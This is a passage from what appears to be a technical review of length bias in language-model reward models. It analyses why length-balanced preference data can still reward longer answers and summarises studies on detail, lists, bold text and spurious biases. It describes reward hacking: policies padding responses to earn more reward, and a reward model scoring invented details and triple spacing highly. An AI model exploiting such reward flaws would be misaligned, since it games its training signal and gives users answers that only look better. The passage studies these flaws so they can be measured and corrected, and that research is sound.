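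The results also depend on the base model. On WebGPT, the correlation between reward and length in Bu and colleagues' ordinary reward models ranged from 0.27 to 0.51. After balancing, it ranged from −0.11 with Vicuna-7B to 0.12 with Llama-3-8B. Llama-7B learned almost nothing from the balanced WebGPT data, while Vicuna-7B learned a fair amount. In preliminary experiments, Bu and colleagues found that with some combinations of model and dataset, the reward model did not exploit length.

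The correlation between reward and length also depends on the test data. The same balanced reward model has a correlation of −0.11 on WebGPT responses, −0.05 on Stack and 0.32 on RM-static. Balancing the training pairs therefore does not guarantee a low correlation on other kinds of text.

The two clearest cases of a surviving correlation both involve Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data. RLCD's dialogues start from prompts in that data, and RM-static is a subset of it, whereas WebGPT and Stack consist of questions and answers. This overlap may be a coincidence. The two reward models had different base models and training pairs, and one correlation is an average within prompts while the other appears to be pooled.

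## Why a balanced training set can still teach a preference for length

After length balancing, the difference in length between two responses no longer predicts on its own which one people chose, but length and content together still can. So what the model learns depends on how length and content are related in the pairs that balancing keeps.

### What balancing does to an ideal reward model

Suppose people care only about the number of useful items in a response, such as facts, steps or examples. Let d be how many more items response A has than response B, and l how many more tokens. Suppose also that people choose A with log-odds βd, where β is the weight of one item. Longer responses tend to contain more items, so they win more often even though people ignore length.

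Write p(l) for the share of pairs with length difference l in which people chose A. Where p(l) is above one half, the developer balances the pairs by keeping all those that A lost and a fraction (1 − p(l)) / p(l) of those that A won. Fithian and Hastie (2014), in *Local case-control sampling*, a statistics paper on thinning out large datasets, give the general rule for this kind of selective dropping. It follows from Bayes' rule: the log-odds in the thinned data equal the original log-odds plus the log of the ratio between the two keeping rates. Here that gives

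log-odds of A in the balanced data = βd + log[(1 − p(l)) / p(l)] = βd − logit p(l)

where logit p = log[p / (1 − p)] converts a probability to log-odds.

An ideal reward model, with unlimited data and enough flexibility to fit any pattern, would learn exactly this. It would give each item the same weight β as before balancing, but would add a length penalty that, on the balanced pairs, offsets the credit longer responses get for their extra items. Without balancing, it would have no length term, because length played no part in people's choices.

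### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers and an idealised setting. Suppose β = 1 and one response in each pair is 100 tokens longer. The number of extra items in the longer response follows a normal distribution with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2, so the longer response has fewer items in about one pair in six. People then choose the longer response about 78% of the time, or with log-odds of about 1.25. Balancing therefore teaches the model to subtract 1.25 for 100 extra tokens.

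To reach an even split, the developer discards about 55% of the pairs, all of which the longer response won. In the discarded pairs, the longer response had 2.6 extra items on average. In the remaining pairs, it has only about 1.3 extra items, yet it wins just half the time. The model can fit both facts only by penalising length. On these balanced pairs, its scores show almost no length preference, with the longer response scoring higher 49% of the time.

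The same model behaves differently on other responses:

| Responses compared | Extra items per 100 extra tokens | Average score gap in favour of the longer response |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced training pairs | 1.3 | about 0 |
| Original, unfiltered pairs | 2 | +0.75 |
| Denser text | 3 | +1.75 |
| Looser text | 0.5 | −0.75 |
| Padding with no new items | 0 | −1.25 |

The balanced model scores the longer response higher in about 65% of the original pairs. Its length correlation on these pairs is positive, but its length effect is negative because padding a response lowers its score. The sign of the correlation also changes between datasets, even though every row uses the same model. A researcher who measured only the correlation on unfiltered responses would conclude that balancing had failed to remove a length bias, and a developer who then added a further length penalty would make the model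 worse.

The penalty also lowers accuracy. On the original pairs, a model that counts items and ignores length matches people's choices 84% of the time. The balanced model matches them 78% of the time, about as often as a rule that always picks the longer response. On RLCD, the balanced model lost seven points of accuracy but kept nearly all of its length correlation. Another possible explanation for this is that a length penalty lowered accuracy on the unfiltered pairs but was too small to cancel the correlation.

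### When labels are noisy, balancing removes more

The size of the penalty depends on how decisively content settles the choice. If the log-odds in favour of the longer response have mean m and standard deviation s, the penalty is roughly

m / √(1 + 0.39 s²)

In the example, m and s are both 2, and the penalty cancels 62% of the longer response's average advantage. With s = 0.5 it would cancel 95%, and with s = 4 only 37%. Balancing should therefore remove nearly all of the length correlation when s is small and most choices are close to a coin toss, but much less of it when s is large and most pairs have a clear winner.

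This matches the order of Singhal and colleagues' results. Their ordinary reward models were least accurate on WebGPT and most accurate on RLCD, and a strong correlation with length survived balancing only on RLCD. A rough calculation gives expected correlations after balancing of about 0.05 on WebGPT, 0.1 on Stack and 0.3 on RLCD. It assumes that score gaps follow a normal distribution, with a spread inferred from each model's accuracy, and that length and content go together in the same way in new samples as in the training pairs. The measured correlations were −0.13, −0.09 and 0.62, so the penalty can explain only about half of the correlation that remained on RLCD.

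### When people like length for its own sake

So far people have been indifferent to length. Now suppose they give every 100 extra tokens a bonus of 0.5, whatever the tokens contain, and that the difference in items between the longer and shorter responses averages zero, with the same standard deviation of 2. The longer response then wins about 57.5% of the time, or log-odds of 0.3. Balancing subtracts only that 0.3 from the 0.5 bonus, so the trained model still gives a bonus of 0.2 for every 100 tokens of padding.

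This again happens because of which pairs balancing drops. Balancing discards pairs that the longer response won, and in those the longer response usually had more items than the shorter one. In the remaining pairs, the longer response has slightly fewer items on average but still wins half the time, so the model learns to reward length itself, which makes up for the difference in items. In this case the length effect survives, and a policy trained on this reward model could earn more reward by padding its responses.

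Longer answers often contain more items, and people may also like length itself. The two terms then have opposite effects on the reward for padding. With the spread used here, padding still raises the reward after balancing only if the bonus for length is more than about 1.7 times the average advantage that longer responses get from their items. Length-heuristic accuracy alone is not enough to tell whether a dataset meets this condition.

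### Real reward models cannot fit the penalty exactly

In the derivation, the weight on detail doesn't change because the ideal model can represent any length penalty needed to fit the balanced data. A real reward model is more limited because it gives each response a single score. Suppose A is 100 tokens longer than B, B is 100 tokens longer than C, and people choose the longer response 78% of the time whether the difference is 100 or 200 tokens. Fitting the balanced pairs requires a penalty of 1.25 for both differences. But score differences add up, so a model that penalises A by 1.25 relative to B, and B by 1.25 relative to C, must penalise A by 2.5 relative to C. The model therefore can't match all three penalties, and the closest fit can change the weights on other features.

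Fithian and Hastie illustrate this problem with an invented example in which eating oatmeal raises the risk of a rare disease for the 10% of people with a family history of it and lowers the risk for everyone else. A logistic regression with a single oatmeal effect estimates a coefficient of +1.4, because most cases come from people with a family history. If researchers instead sample equal numbers of sick and healthy people, the same regression estimates −0.83. The sampling changed only the proportion of cases, but the estimated effect reversed because the model was too simple. A large language model is much more flexible than this regression, so the example shows only that dropping pairs by label can distort a feature the developer never meant to change.

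### Balanced on average, unbalanced for each kind of prompt

Developers usually balance a dataset as a whole. Suppose half of the pairs answer how-to questions, where the longer response wins 70% of the time, and half answer simple factual questions, where it wins 30% of the time. If both halves have the same mix of length differences, the dataset is already balanced and the developer removes nothing. But a reward model takes the prompt as input, so it can learn to score the longer response 0.85 higher on how-to questions and 0.85 lower on factual questions. A researcher who measures the correlation between the model's scores and response length on a test set of mostly how-to questions will find a clear preference for length.

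Balancing can also create such differences. For example, a data set might contain 1,000 pairs at a given length difference, 800 from one kind of prompt and 200 from another. If the longer response wins in 660 of them, the developer balances the pairs by keeping only about 52% of those wins.

| Kind of prompt | Longer response wins, before | Longer response wins, after |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations (800 pairs) | 70% | 55% |
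| Short questions (200 pairs) | 50% | 34% |
| All pairs | 66% | 50% |

Balancing shifts the log-odds by the same amount, about 0.66, for both kinds of prompt. This leaves a preference for length on explanations and creates a preference for short answers on the short questions, where people had no preference about length. The two cancel out in the overall figure of 50%. Balancing each kind of prompt separately would remove this problem, but the developer would need to know which kinds matter and have enough pairs of each. Another way to handle it is the prompt-dependent length weight in the method of Bu and colleagues.

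### From training pairs to several answers by one policy

Researchers often measure a length correlation on responses that differ from the training pairs. Each of RLCD's training pairs contains a deliberately helpful response and a deliberately unhelpful one, whereas Singhal and colleagues measured the correlation on eight ordinary samples per prompt, all from one policy.

This can raise the correlation in two ways. Extra tokens may add more useful content to the policy's answers than they did to the training pairs, as in the "denser text" row of the worked example. The training pairs fix the length penalty, which will be too small for such answers.

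The correlation between length and score can also rise without any change in how much the extra tokens contain. If the answers differ less in ways unrelated to length, length accounts for more of the variation in their scores. Suppose the balanced model's scores rise by 0.75 per 100 tokens on average, and the answers' lengths have a standard deviation of 100 tokens. If the rest of the score has a standard deviation of 1.4, the correlation between length and score is 0.47. If it has a standard deviation of 0.7, the correlation is 0.73. In RLCD's training pairs, an evasive or dismissive tone may often identify the losing response. Eight sincere attempts at an answer differ much less in this respect, so the differences in their scores depend more on length and whatever comes with it.

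### Familiar pairs and unseen pairs

A reward model may treat new pairs differently from the ones it trained on, even when the data is similar. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, measured this on two collections of human preferences, PRISM and Community, with about 58,000 and 137,000 pairs. For each collection, they trained 25 copies of a small reward model based on Llama-3.2-1B, each on a random subset of the pairs. Every pair was in the training data for 20 of the models and held out from the other five, so they could compare how well the models ranked the same pair with and without training on it.

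They then trained a small neural network to predict these two results from the differences between the responses, and estimated how much each difference contributed to the prediction. On PRISM, one measure of length, the number of lemmas (words counted by dictionary form), contributed an average of 0.16 for unseen pairs and 0.07 for pairs the models had trained on. The difference was smaller for the number of tokens, at 0.07 and 0.04. The models tended to rank unseen pairs correctly when the chosen response was longer or more complex. When the chosen response was simpler, they did much better if they had trained on that pair. Pairs that the models ranked correctly only after training on them often had a very brief chosen response, sometimes a single word.

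Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that reward models learn a general rule in favour of length and memorise the exceptions. If the same thing happens on balanced data, a model could lower its training loss by memorising the pairs in which the shorter response won, and still favour longer responses in new pairs. But their datasets were not balanced by length, so the study doesn't show whether this happens on balanced data. Their estimates are also associations, and longer responses may have been better in ways the 84 annotated features didn't capture. With only five held-out models per pair, the estimates of performance on unseen pairs are noisy. A smaller set of runs with a larger model led to the same conclusions.

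Singhal and colleagues suspect that easy pairs also explain why length preferences survive balancing. Their evidence is the confidence values they used for truncation, most of which were near zero. When they grouped pairs by confidence, the share in which the longer response was preferred rose steadily with confidence. The preferred response was usually the longer one in pairs the model ranked confidently and correctly, and usually the shorter one in pairs it ranked confidently and wrongly. This pattern describes the preference well but doesn't identify its cause, because a model that had learned to favour length for any other reason would also be confidently right when the longer response wins and confidently wrong when it loses.

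Machine-learning models also tend to learn simple features before complex ones, and *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) argues that a balanced dataset is therefore not enough to prevent bias.

### Too little balancing and too much

Balancing by length may leave other features that predict the choice. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) argue in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* that balancing those features too cannot work as a general solution. Their paper is an opinion piece about text classifiers and supports the argument with very small examples.

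In the first example, a sentiment classifier trains on four phrases, with "very good" and "not bad" labelled positive and "very bad" and "not good" labelled negative. Each of the four words appears once with each label, so no single word predicts the answer. A model can still get every training example right by memorising pairs of words. It may then treat "very good" as a sign of approval and misclassify "not very good". To rule out this shortcut, a developer would have to balance pairs of words as well as single words.

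In the second example, the label is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. Neither input predicts the label on its own, but the two together determine it. Balancing every combination of the two would require each combination to appear equally often with both labels, which would leave nothing to learn. Schwartz and Stanovsky extend this to texts of any length and conclude that a dataset balanced for every combination of features contains no signal.

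The derivation above gives the same result for preference pairs. If a developer balances on items as well as length, the log-odds in the balanced data become βd − βd = 0. If people care only about items, this removes what the reward model is supposed to learn. Joshi, Pan and He (2022) distinguish two kinds of feature in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* Some, such as punctuation in a review, are irrelevant to the label, and a model should ignore them. Others, such as the word "not", matter in a way that depends on the context, and even a perfect reader has to use them. Padding is the first kind. The number of items is closer to the second, because another item helps in some answers and not in others.

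Schwartz and Stanovsky also question whether removing such correlations is desirable, since a reader who lacks context needs a sensible default, such as assuming that people like receiving gifts. But they concede that balancing removes some misleading correlations and can improve performance on new data. Their argument rules out a complete solution but doesn't establish how much a partial one achieves. Experiments on other classifiers are more informative on that question.

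Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023), in *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, come closest to addressing the concern about proxies of length. They studied classifiers that judge how two sentences are related, including whether one follows from the other and whether two questions mean the same thing. No single word should settle such a judgment, but in one dataset the word "nobody" appeared in 2,368 training examples labelled as contradictions and only 13 with any other label. They weighted the training examples to make thousands of words less predictive of the label at once, which worked on three of four datasets. Models trained on the reweighted data were somewhat less biased, but still did clearly better on examples where the usual association between words and labels held.

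One possible reason is that reweighting can't add variety. 13 unusual examples are still only 13 examples, however much weight they get. Serrano and colleagues also found that the weights that made single words less predictive made some two-word phrases more predictive, so a model could recover the old associations from the phrases. Length balancing could have a similar effect if another feature carries the same information as length, though their experiment doesn't show that it does.

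In *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024) planted misleading cues in data to test when balancing works. They trained image classifiers to tell small digits from large ones. Each training image had red or blue noise at the top, and the colour usually matched the label. They then tested the classifiers on images where the colour was unrelated to the digit.

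Balancing colour against label worked well in the simplest case. Accuracy on the neutral images rose from 72% to 88%, and accuracy on the worst-performing combination of digit and colour rose from 38% to 84%. It failed when the experimenters added a second cue, a green cross whose position also correlated with the label, and balanced only the colour. The classifier reached 77% accuracy on its own balanced data but 65% on neutral images. *DPA* (2024) reports a similar failure with photographs. A model trained on a set balanced by gender and by whether a sink was present still linked the two, because the researchers had added a tiny cue to the pixels that they did not balance.

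Balancing also failed when the colour of the noise depended on both the digit and the cue. Accuracy on neutral images was 67%, and the classifier got almost every image wrong in the combination where it did worst. Length resembles this case more than the simplest one, since a response can't include more items without using more words.

In another experiment, where the label depends on the text as it does in preference data, Schrouff and colleagues trained a model to predict whether readers found a product review helpful. They attached meaningless letters to common words as a misleading cue. Balancing made the model rely less on the letters. They report a large loss of accuracy, with the balanced model scoring 57% on data like its training data, against 66% for a model trained without balancing the cue. But the second model could use the cue to reach 66%. On neutral reviews the balanced model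 was slightly better, at 58% against 56%, so much of the apparent loss comes from no longer using the cue. The same may be true of reward models that lose accuracy after length balancing.

The most favourable evidence for balancing comes from chest X-rays. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained disease classifiers on images from one hospital or two. If a disease is more common at one hospital, a classifier trained on both can use signs of where an image was taken as a shortcut for predicting the disease. Adding the second hospital's images lowered accuracy on the worst-served group in 47 of 108 settings. In 45 of those 47, making the disease equally common in both sets of images raised that accuracy compared with using the unbalanced data. In the other 61 settings, where the second hospital's images had helped, balancing lowered accuracy in 26.

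Compton and colleagues attribute most of that harm to the images they had to discard. When they kept the size of the training set fixed, worst-group accuracy fell in 16% of settings instead of 27%. Length balancing discards at least a quarter of the RLCD pairs, so it may well do similar harm. They also cite theory showing that balancing can fail when a classifier can't tell with certainty which hospital an image came from. That doesn't apply to length, because the text of a response determines its length exactly.

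### Which explanations fit the surviving correlations

On RLCD, the ordinary reward model separated winners from losers fairly well, so balancing would have added only a modest length penalty relative to the spread of its scores. That alone predicts a correlation of about 0.3. Switching from deliberately contrasting pairs to eight ordinary answers could explain the rest, because it removes differences unrelated to length and may change how much content the extra words add. If longer responses won on some kinds of prompt and lost on others, that could also contribute, provided the sampling prompts contained more of the first kind.

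The RLCD pairs could also still favour length itself, even though no people judged them. The instruction to be helpful may have made the language model write more words without adding content, and the automatic label would have marked the padded response as preferred, just as if a person had chosen it.

The RM-static result involves a larger change of data, because Bu and colleagues balanced WebGPT, which consists of answers to single questions, and then scored turns in a dialogue. A length penalty fitted to single answers could be too weak for dialogue if extra words there add more of what the model rewards. The same model's correlation was slightly negative on WebGPT and Stack but clearly positive on RM-static, similar to the sign changes in the worked example. Pooling over prompts may also have raised the RM-static correlation.

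Neither study tested any of these explanations, which predict different effects from padding an answer. Padding should lower the score if balancing added a length penalty and the correlation comes from content, but raise it if part of a bonus for length survived.

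## Whether detail, item count and structure carry the preference

A reward model can still score longer responses higher after length balancing if those responses contain more of something else it rewards. The main candidates are detail, the number of items, and visible structure such as paragraphs, lists and bold text. A feature can explain the preference only if it increases with length and the reward model rewards it when length stays the same. Showing that a feature explains the remaining preference would require testing the second condition on a reward model trained on length-balanced pairs, which nobody appears to have done. The available studies test ordinary reward models, or general language models prompted to act as judges, so they can only show which explanations are plausible.

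### Detail

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, argue that AI judges which seem to favour length mostly favour information. They split the judged quality of an answer into two parts:

quality ∝ desirability + information mass

Desirability is the probability that a judge accepts the answer. It covers correctness, consistency and the absence of toxic language, and by definition it doesn't depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, measured as conditional entropy. Language-model researchers calculate this by applying von Neumann's entropy formula to a matrix of a model's internal representations of a text. Roughly, it is high when the text covers many different things and low when the text repeats itself, so a false statement can add as much information mass as a true one.

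Hu and colleagues vary desirability by changing the instructions they give GPT-4 when it writes the answers, and try to keep information mass about the same. They have no separate measure of desirability. GPT-4 also judges each answer against its own ordinary answer to the same prompt, so a win rate of 50% means no difference. Repeating an answer three times tripled its length without adding information, and its win rate fell below 50%. Long answers full of broad, unrelated details also lost. So this judge doesn't always reward length, but repeating a whole answer is such an obvious fault that the repetition result is weak evidence about subtler padding.

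The researchers then asked GPT-4 for concise and detailed answers. The detailed answers had higher information mass and win rates, but they were also longer. To separate the effect of information mass from that of length, the researchers had GPT-4 write reference answers in five length bands, each 200 words wide, and compared each answer with a reference from its own band. Twenty-five people who work on language models in industry judged the same comparisons.

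| Answers by GPT-4 | People, ordinary reference | People, reference in same band | GPT-4 as judge, ordinary reference | GPT-4 as judge, same band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 29.6% | 16.0% | 28.4% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 56.0% | 65.8% | 55.4% |
| Detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 58.9% | 70.2% | 57.8% |

Matching for length removed about half of the detailed answers' advantage with people, so people seem to value something in a detailed answer besides its length. The results for concise answers are harder to interpret because the length bands are wide. The references in the shortest band averaged 146 words, and a much shorter concise answer could still count as matched.

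The framework is also hard to disprove. When GPT-4 wrote to a word limit, its win rate rose from 21% for answers under 200 words to 71% for answers of 600 to 800 words, then fell to 67% for the longest band, even though information mass rose throughout. Hu and colleagues attribute the fall to lower desirability, but without a separate measure of desirability, they could give the same explanation for any result that information mass fails to predict.

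Their only evidence on trained reward models comes from one comparison. Ten widely used reward models scored the concise, ordinary and detailed answers, and all ten gave the detailed answers the highest average score and the concise ones the lowest. In nine of the ten, the average score rose more from concise to ordinary than from ordinary to detailed. Length varied along with detail, so the scores can't show whether the models were rewarding detail or length.

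Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, measure the two separately. They also study AI judges rather than trained reward models. Their judges are vision-language models, which take images as well as text, and they pick the better of two answers to a question about an image. An answer is more informative the more it adds to a minimal reply, through explanations, facts, context or examples. GPT-4o decides which answer is more informative without seeing the image, and it agreed with people more than 90% of the time in a sample of 200 pairs.

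A judge's informativeness bias is its accuracy when people preferred the more informative answer minus its accuracy when they preferred the less informative one. Length bias is the same difference for longer and shorter answers. GPT-4o was right on 85.3% of pairs where people preferred the more informative answer and 26.3% where they preferred the less informative one, an informativeness bias of 59 points. Its length bias was 33 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash had an informativeness bias of 41 points and a length bias of 10.

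To hold length fixed, the researchers told GPT-4o to pad the shorter answer with repetition or wordier phrasing but no new information, and kept only pairs within five words of each other. Across four judges and two benchmarks, informativeness bias fell from a range of 32 to 61 points to a range of 26 to 45.5. Most of the preference for informative answers therefore remained when the answers were about the same length.

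Padding the shorter answers may have inflated the remaining preference for informative ones. The shorter answer is usually the less informative one, so padding mostly made less informative answers clumsier, and a judge that penalises clumsy writing would choose the informative answer more often for that reason. The accuracy gap, like the split by length, can also reflect a failure to detect errors, in this case errors about the image. Zou and colleagues reply that judges often gave the right answer when asked the question directly but then chose the wrong one when judging. They show this only through examples and don't report how often it happened.

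They also tested whether reducing informativeness bias reduces length bias. The judge first corrects both answers against the image, merges them into one reference, and then compares the originals with it. For GPT-4o, this lowered informativeness bias from 59 to 45 points and length bias from 33 to 20, although the method doesn't target length. This fits their view that much of the apparent preference for length comes from a preference for information. But the method also raised overall accuracy by nine points, and a more accurate judge will tend to have smaller biases of every kind.

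### Lists, bold text and paragraphs

Item count and list format are easy to confuse. A language model asked for five countries that start with S can write "Spain, Sweden, Switzerland, Singapore, Senegal" on one line or as a numbered list, and both answers have five items. Experiments on list format change how the items are laid out but not how many there are, so they provide no evidence about whether reward models favour answers with more items.

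Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) ran the main experiment of this kind in *From Lists to Emojis*. They removed a given kind of formatting from responses that contained it, which gave 200 pairs per format with the same content and almost the same length. A reward model with no preference about the format should choose the formatted version about half the time.

| Reward model | Chose bold | Chose list |
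|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% |
| OffsetBias | 77.5% | 84% |
| ArmoRM | 98% | 50.5% |
| Llama-3-8B trained on UltraFeedback | 89% | 92.5% |
| The same, without pairs containing bold or lists | 49% | 52.5% |

Most of these models strongly favour bold text when length is nearly fixed, so bold can raise a score independently of length. The preference for lists varies much more between models, and ArmoRM has none.

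The preferences partly follow the training data. In about 50,000 comparisons by users of the website LMSYS Arena, 7.6% of preferred responses contained bold text, against 4.5% of the others, and 38.8% contained lists, against 31.7%. The preferred responses were also longer, at 192 words against 160. Balancing such data by length would remove the difference in length but wouldn't necessarily remove the differences in bold text and lists.

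A small number of pairs can teach a reward model to prefer certain formatting. Zhang and colleagues started with about 72,000 pairs without the format in question, then added pairs whose responses differed only in that the chosen one had it. Adding about 500 bold pairs (0.7%) raised the preference for bold from 57.5% to 88%, and the same proportion of list pairs raised the preference for lists from 51% to 77.5%. The two responses in such a pair differ by only a few tokens, so length balancing would probably leave many of these pairs in the data.

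Zhang and colleagues take the 57.5% as evidence that a preference for bold survives when no training pair contains it. This would closely parallel a length preference that survives balancing, but the evidence is weak. With 200 test pairs, sampling error is about seven points in either direction. In another run (last row of the table), they deleted every pair containing bold or lists, and the preference for bold was 49%. The deletion removed 57% of the data, and accuracy on difficult chat questions fell from 71.4% to 64.4%.

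OffsetBias is a version of FsfairX trained further to counter several biases, including length bias. The extra training weakened the preference for bold text but raised the preference for lists from 68.5% to 84%, an increase too large to attribute to chance. A correction can therefore strengthen a preference it doesn't target. Because the training targeted several biases at once, we can't tell whether the length correction caused the increase.

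Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) come nearer to isolating length in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* by applying two length corrections to trained reward models. One subtracts 0.001 from the score for every character, and the other, from Huang and colleagues, removes the overall length trend. Each reward model then scored five responses to each of about 60,000 prompts, and the highest- and lowest-scoring responses became a new preference pair. The table shows how often the preferred response had more of each feature than the rejected one.

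| Reward model and correction | Length | Paragraphs | Exclamation marks | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM, none | 54.9% | 55.9% | 67.6% | 65.3% |
| GRM, length penalty | 25.7% | 39.1% | 59.0% | 55.4% |
| GRM, trend removed | 52.7% | 55.2% | 66.3% | 63.5% |
| FsfairX, none | 63.2% | 57.4% | 52.0% | 67.1% |
| FsfairX, length penalty | 41.1% | 46.3% | 48.7% | 59.3% |
| FsfairX, trend removed | 41.7% | 44.1% | 47.6% | 61.3% |

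The preference for more paragraphs closely follows the preference for length. Whenever a correction made shorter responses win more often, responses with fewer paragraphs also won more often. A preference for bold text, however, can survive a correction that reverses the preference for length. With the length penalty on GRM, the longer response won only 26% of the time, but the response with more bold text still won 55% of the time.

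Neither correction changes the reward model itself, however. Subtracting a fixed amount per character doesn't change how it scores paragraphs. The paragraph figure falls because shorter responses have fewer paragraphs. This shows that paragraph count is a proxy for length, but not whether the reward model would score a response higher for an extra line break at the same length. The responses also differ in content, so those with more bold text may be better for other reasons.

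Correcting for length may also make the policy use more exclamation marks. Gemma 2, trained on the pairs labelled by GRM, used an average of 0.50 exclamation marks per answer without a correction, 0.66 with the length penalty and 0.62 with the trend removed. There was no such increase with FsfairX. The reason for the increase with GRM is unclear, because the length penalty had made GRM's pairs favour exclamation marks less than they did without a correction.

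Shinoda and colleagues propose a different correction, CIRM, which edits neurons inside the reward model. They find neurons whose activity rises or falls with length, paragraphs, bold text, exclamation marks or word overlap with the prompt, and fix them at their median values. In GRM, this lowered the figures for length and paragraphs to about 52% and the one for exclamation marks to 62%, but left bold at 65%. In FsfairX, where they changed far fewer neurons, it had almost no effect. They edited the neurons for all five features together, so these figures don't show how editing the length neurons alone would affect the other preferences. Accuracy fell slightly on pairs where the better response had fewer paragraphs, although editing the paragraph neurons should have raised it. Shinoda and colleagues suggest that edits for other features may have interfered.

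### Spacing and invented content

The studies so far began with a list of features to test. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, instead used a language model to search for features that bias Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open reward model trained on curated preference data.

The search runs separately on each of 20 topics. A language model reads sampled responses with their scores and proposes features that might raise the score. Other language models then rewrite responses to add or remove each feature, with instructions to change as little as possible and keep the length and content about the same. A feature's effect is the average score with it minus the average score without it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judges the same pairs, and a feature counts as a bias if the reward model favours it and Claude does not. The search keeps the most promising features,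 generates variations and repeats. It produced 17 candidates, 10 of which passed a final test on new prompts.

One bias was towards triple spaces between words in answers to questions about politics. It was found by starting from an incorrect suggestion that the reward model favoured spelling mistakes. Variations on that idea led to repeated words, which lowered the score, and then to extra spacing, which raised it. In the round that produced it, triple spacing raised the score by 0.41 on average, but Claude preferred the triple-spaced version only 3% of the time. In a Bradley–Terry model, a gap of 0.41 corresponds to a 60% chance that people prefer the higher-scoring response. The bias appeared on most conversational topics, but not all.

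Extra spaces make a text longer in characters without adding a word, so this is close to a pure length effect. It could also be a quirk of how the model represents unusual spacing. The search doesn't distinguish between these explanations, which would require comparing extra spaces with other padding that adds no content.

Invented detail had a much larger effect. On questions about plausible events that never happened, the search found that the reward model favoured short quotations attributed to a named official. Wang and colleagues suspected that this was part of a broader pattern, so they tested specific but false details about the event. These raised the score by 2.52, a predicted preference of 93%. Claude preferred the version with invented details only 16% of the time. This is the clearest sign among these results that a trained reward model can reward the appearance of detail when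 length is held roughly fixed. Length was only roughly fixed because it is hard to add details without adding some words.

Wang and colleagues also used the same method to measure formatting biases. Across a broad mix of prompts, bold text raised the score by 0.39 and lists had no effect (0.02). On requests for how-to guides, bold text raised it by 1.04 and lists by 2.30. A list may be the better format for a sequence of steps, so the larger effect of lists on these prompts isn't necessarily a fault. If how-to answers with lists also tend to be longer, the preference for lists could produce a correlation between length and score on those prompts.

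These results all come from one family of reward models, and the search tests only what a language model proposes. *RewardExplainer* (2026) used explanations of 50 scored pairs to look for biases in another reward model, RM-Mistral-7B, and also arrived at six features more specific than length.

### When detail is what people wanted

A preference for detail can be good or bad, depending on whether the detail helps the person asking. Suppose someone asks whether they can take ibuprofen with their blood pressure tablets. "Occasional use is often fine, but check with your pharmacist" is a reasonable short answer. A longer one might add that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure, that it can harm the kidneys when taken with some blood pressure drugs, and that paracetamol is often a safer choice. Each addition could change what the person does. A reward model that scores the longer answer higher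 has learned something people want, and a correction that removed this preference would make the model worse.

Medical benchmarks deliberately reward answers for meeting more criteria. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) scores answers this way, and its developers asked two language models for concise, default and detailed answers to 406 clinical scenarios. The median length of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's answers rose from about 500 characters to 1,900, and its score rose too. Qwen3.8-Max's answers also scored higher as they got longer. Some of that gain probably reflects better answers, since an answer that mentions more of the relevant diagnoses is more useful. But a longer answer also has more chances to meet a criterion by luck.

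Rewarding detail can favour an answer that only looks more helpful, as in Zou and colleagues' example of a photograph of a park. The task is to name the park, but its name isn't visible. One answer correctly explains this, while the other names a park and claims that the name is carved on a bench. The judge chose the second answer, although the same model, when asked for the name directly, replied that it could not be determined.

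Adding correct detail can also lower a response's score. When a prompt asked for the capital of Italy, the reward model in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) gave its highest score to the single word "Rome". The score fell when the response added that the city is also known as the Eternal City. This is one prompt and one unusual reward model, trained to give meaningful scores partway through a response, but it shows that reward models don't always favour more detail.

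These examples suggest a test, which is to add the detail to an answer, leave everything else unchanged, and ask people whether the answer got better. If the score rises and people say the answer improved, the reward model is tracking quality, but if they say it didn't, the model has learned a shortcut. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) similarly describes length bias as a preference for longer responses even when the extra text adds no substance, and suggests that the bias arises because length tends to accompany comprehensiveness.

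A feature that improves answers can become clutter as a policy produces more of it. The first few relevant points improve an answer, but a twentieth may only make them harder to find. A scoring scheme that credits every point and never penalises clutter will keep rewarding additions after they stop helping. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues in which a policy trained against written scoring criteria produced longer answers. Criteria met by including something carried 90% of the weight, and longer answers to the same prompt met more of them. Longer answers did no better on criteria met by leaving something out.

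We can't tell from existing data on length balancing which kind of detail a reward model rewards, because Bu and colleagues' split by length doesn't show why people chose the longer answers.

### The missing experiment

To determine whether detail and item count explain the preference for longer responses, an experiment would train reward models on length-balanced pairs, vary item count and detail at fixed length, and compare the results with those of a control trained on unbalanced pairs. Zhang and colleagues came closest to this design. They trained reward models with and without a correction to the pairs and tested both on edited responses, but they corrected for bold text and lists, not length. Shinoda and colleagues corrected for length and examined other features, but only after training and on responses that differed in content.

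RLCD and Stack would be good datasets to start with, because the length correlation survived balancing on RLCD and disappeared on Stack. For each dataset, researchers would train several reward models on the balanced pairs and several more on an equally large random sample of the original pairs. The random sample would let them separate the effect of balancing from the effect of having less data.

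The test responses need some care, because length ties the features together:

length = number of items × words per item + filler

At a fixed length, more items leave fewer words for each item or less room for filler. A fair test therefore has to specify what the new material replaces. Four versions of each answer would be enough to separate the three parts:

| Version | Items | Words per item | Words of filler | Total words |
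|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 3 | 25 | 0 | 75 |
| Padded | 3 | 25 | 75 | 150 |
| Detailed | 3 | 50 | 0 | 150 |
| More items | 6 | 25 | 0 | 150 |

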